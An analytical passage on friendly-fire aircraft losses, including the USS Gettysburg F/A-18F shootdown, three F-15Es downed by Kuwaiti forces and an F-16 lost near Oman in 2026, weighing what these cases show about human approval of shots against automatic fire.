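Much less is known about the friendly fire losses in the 2026 war with Iran. Three American F-15E fighters went down in the war's early weeks, and *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) counts them as friendly fire losses. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* attributes the shootdown to Kuwaiti forces. The pilot in its headline ejected, and about a month later a surface-to-air missile hit the jet he was flying over Iran.

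These reports do not establish whether a missile crew or a fighter pilot fired at the F-15Es, who gave the order or what the Kuwaitis could see. It is also unclear whether the F-15Es were answering IFF in a mode that the Kuwaiti equipment could read, and no control status is on record. A US status would not automatically have bound Kuwaiti forces, since allies may have their own rules for authorizing a shot. If one continuing error caused all three losses, it would also be unclear why nobody stopped it after the first.

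In the latest case, the pilot of an Air Force F-16 ejected near the coast of Oman on December 4, 2026. Two days later, Central Command published a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft." According to Slayton, it was unclear whether anything had directly hit the F-16. The pilot was in good condition and a full investigation was under way.

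Central Command called the setting "highly dynamic" and said that Iranian drones and missiles had been threatening ships and US forces nearby. "Incorrect targeting" could mean a mistaken identification, a weapon aimed at the wrong track after a correct identification, or something else. The preliminary finding doesn't establish which of these happened, or whether a pilot approved a shot. Weapons control statuses apply to fighters as well as ground units, so one may well have been in force, but none has been made public.

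| | F/A-18F, December 2024 | Three F-15Es, early 2026 | F-16, December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fired | USS Gettysburg, with SM-2 missiles | Kuwaiti forces; weapon not established | Another US aircraft targeted the F-16; a hit is not confirmed |
| Who decided | The cruiser's crew, by press accounts of the investigation | Not established | Not established |
| Identification available | The jets were returning to the group's own carrier; IFF evidence not established | Not established | Not established |
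| Weapons control status | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| State of the findings | Navy investigation complete | No detailed findings to draw on | Preliminary; investigation under way |

### What the cases can show about human approval

The Gettysburg case shows that human approval does not by itself protect friendly aircraft. The Tornado shootdown supports this, since that crew most likely had to approve the shot. In both cases, people wrongly accepted that a friendly aircraft was a missile. The F-15E and F-16 cases aren't yet evidence for or against human approval, because the roles of people and software in those decisions aren't known.

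None of these cases shows that automatic fire would have been safer. To compare the two, we would need to know how often crews refuse to fire at friendly aircraft that the system has wrongly presented as targets, and those refusals rarely make the news. Suppose software proposes 20 mistaken shots and crews reject 17 of them. The public would hear of three shootdowns that people had approved, and might conclude that human approval was useless, although it had prevented 85 percent of the errors.

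Someone may have recognized the third aircraft that the Gettysburg targeted as friendly and held back, as in these refusals. But the aircraft may also have survived because the crew was slower or because it moved out of the way, and then its survival would not be evidence that human judgment works.

The opposite comparison is also unreliable, because crews use automatic fire mainly against missiles and rockets and tend to decide about aircraft themselves. Shots that people approved would therefore probably bring down more friendly aircraft, even if people were the better judges. A fair test would compare the two methods on the same tracks. For instance, testers could run the software in automatic mode on recorded air pictures, with no weapons connected, and compare its choices with what the crews did.
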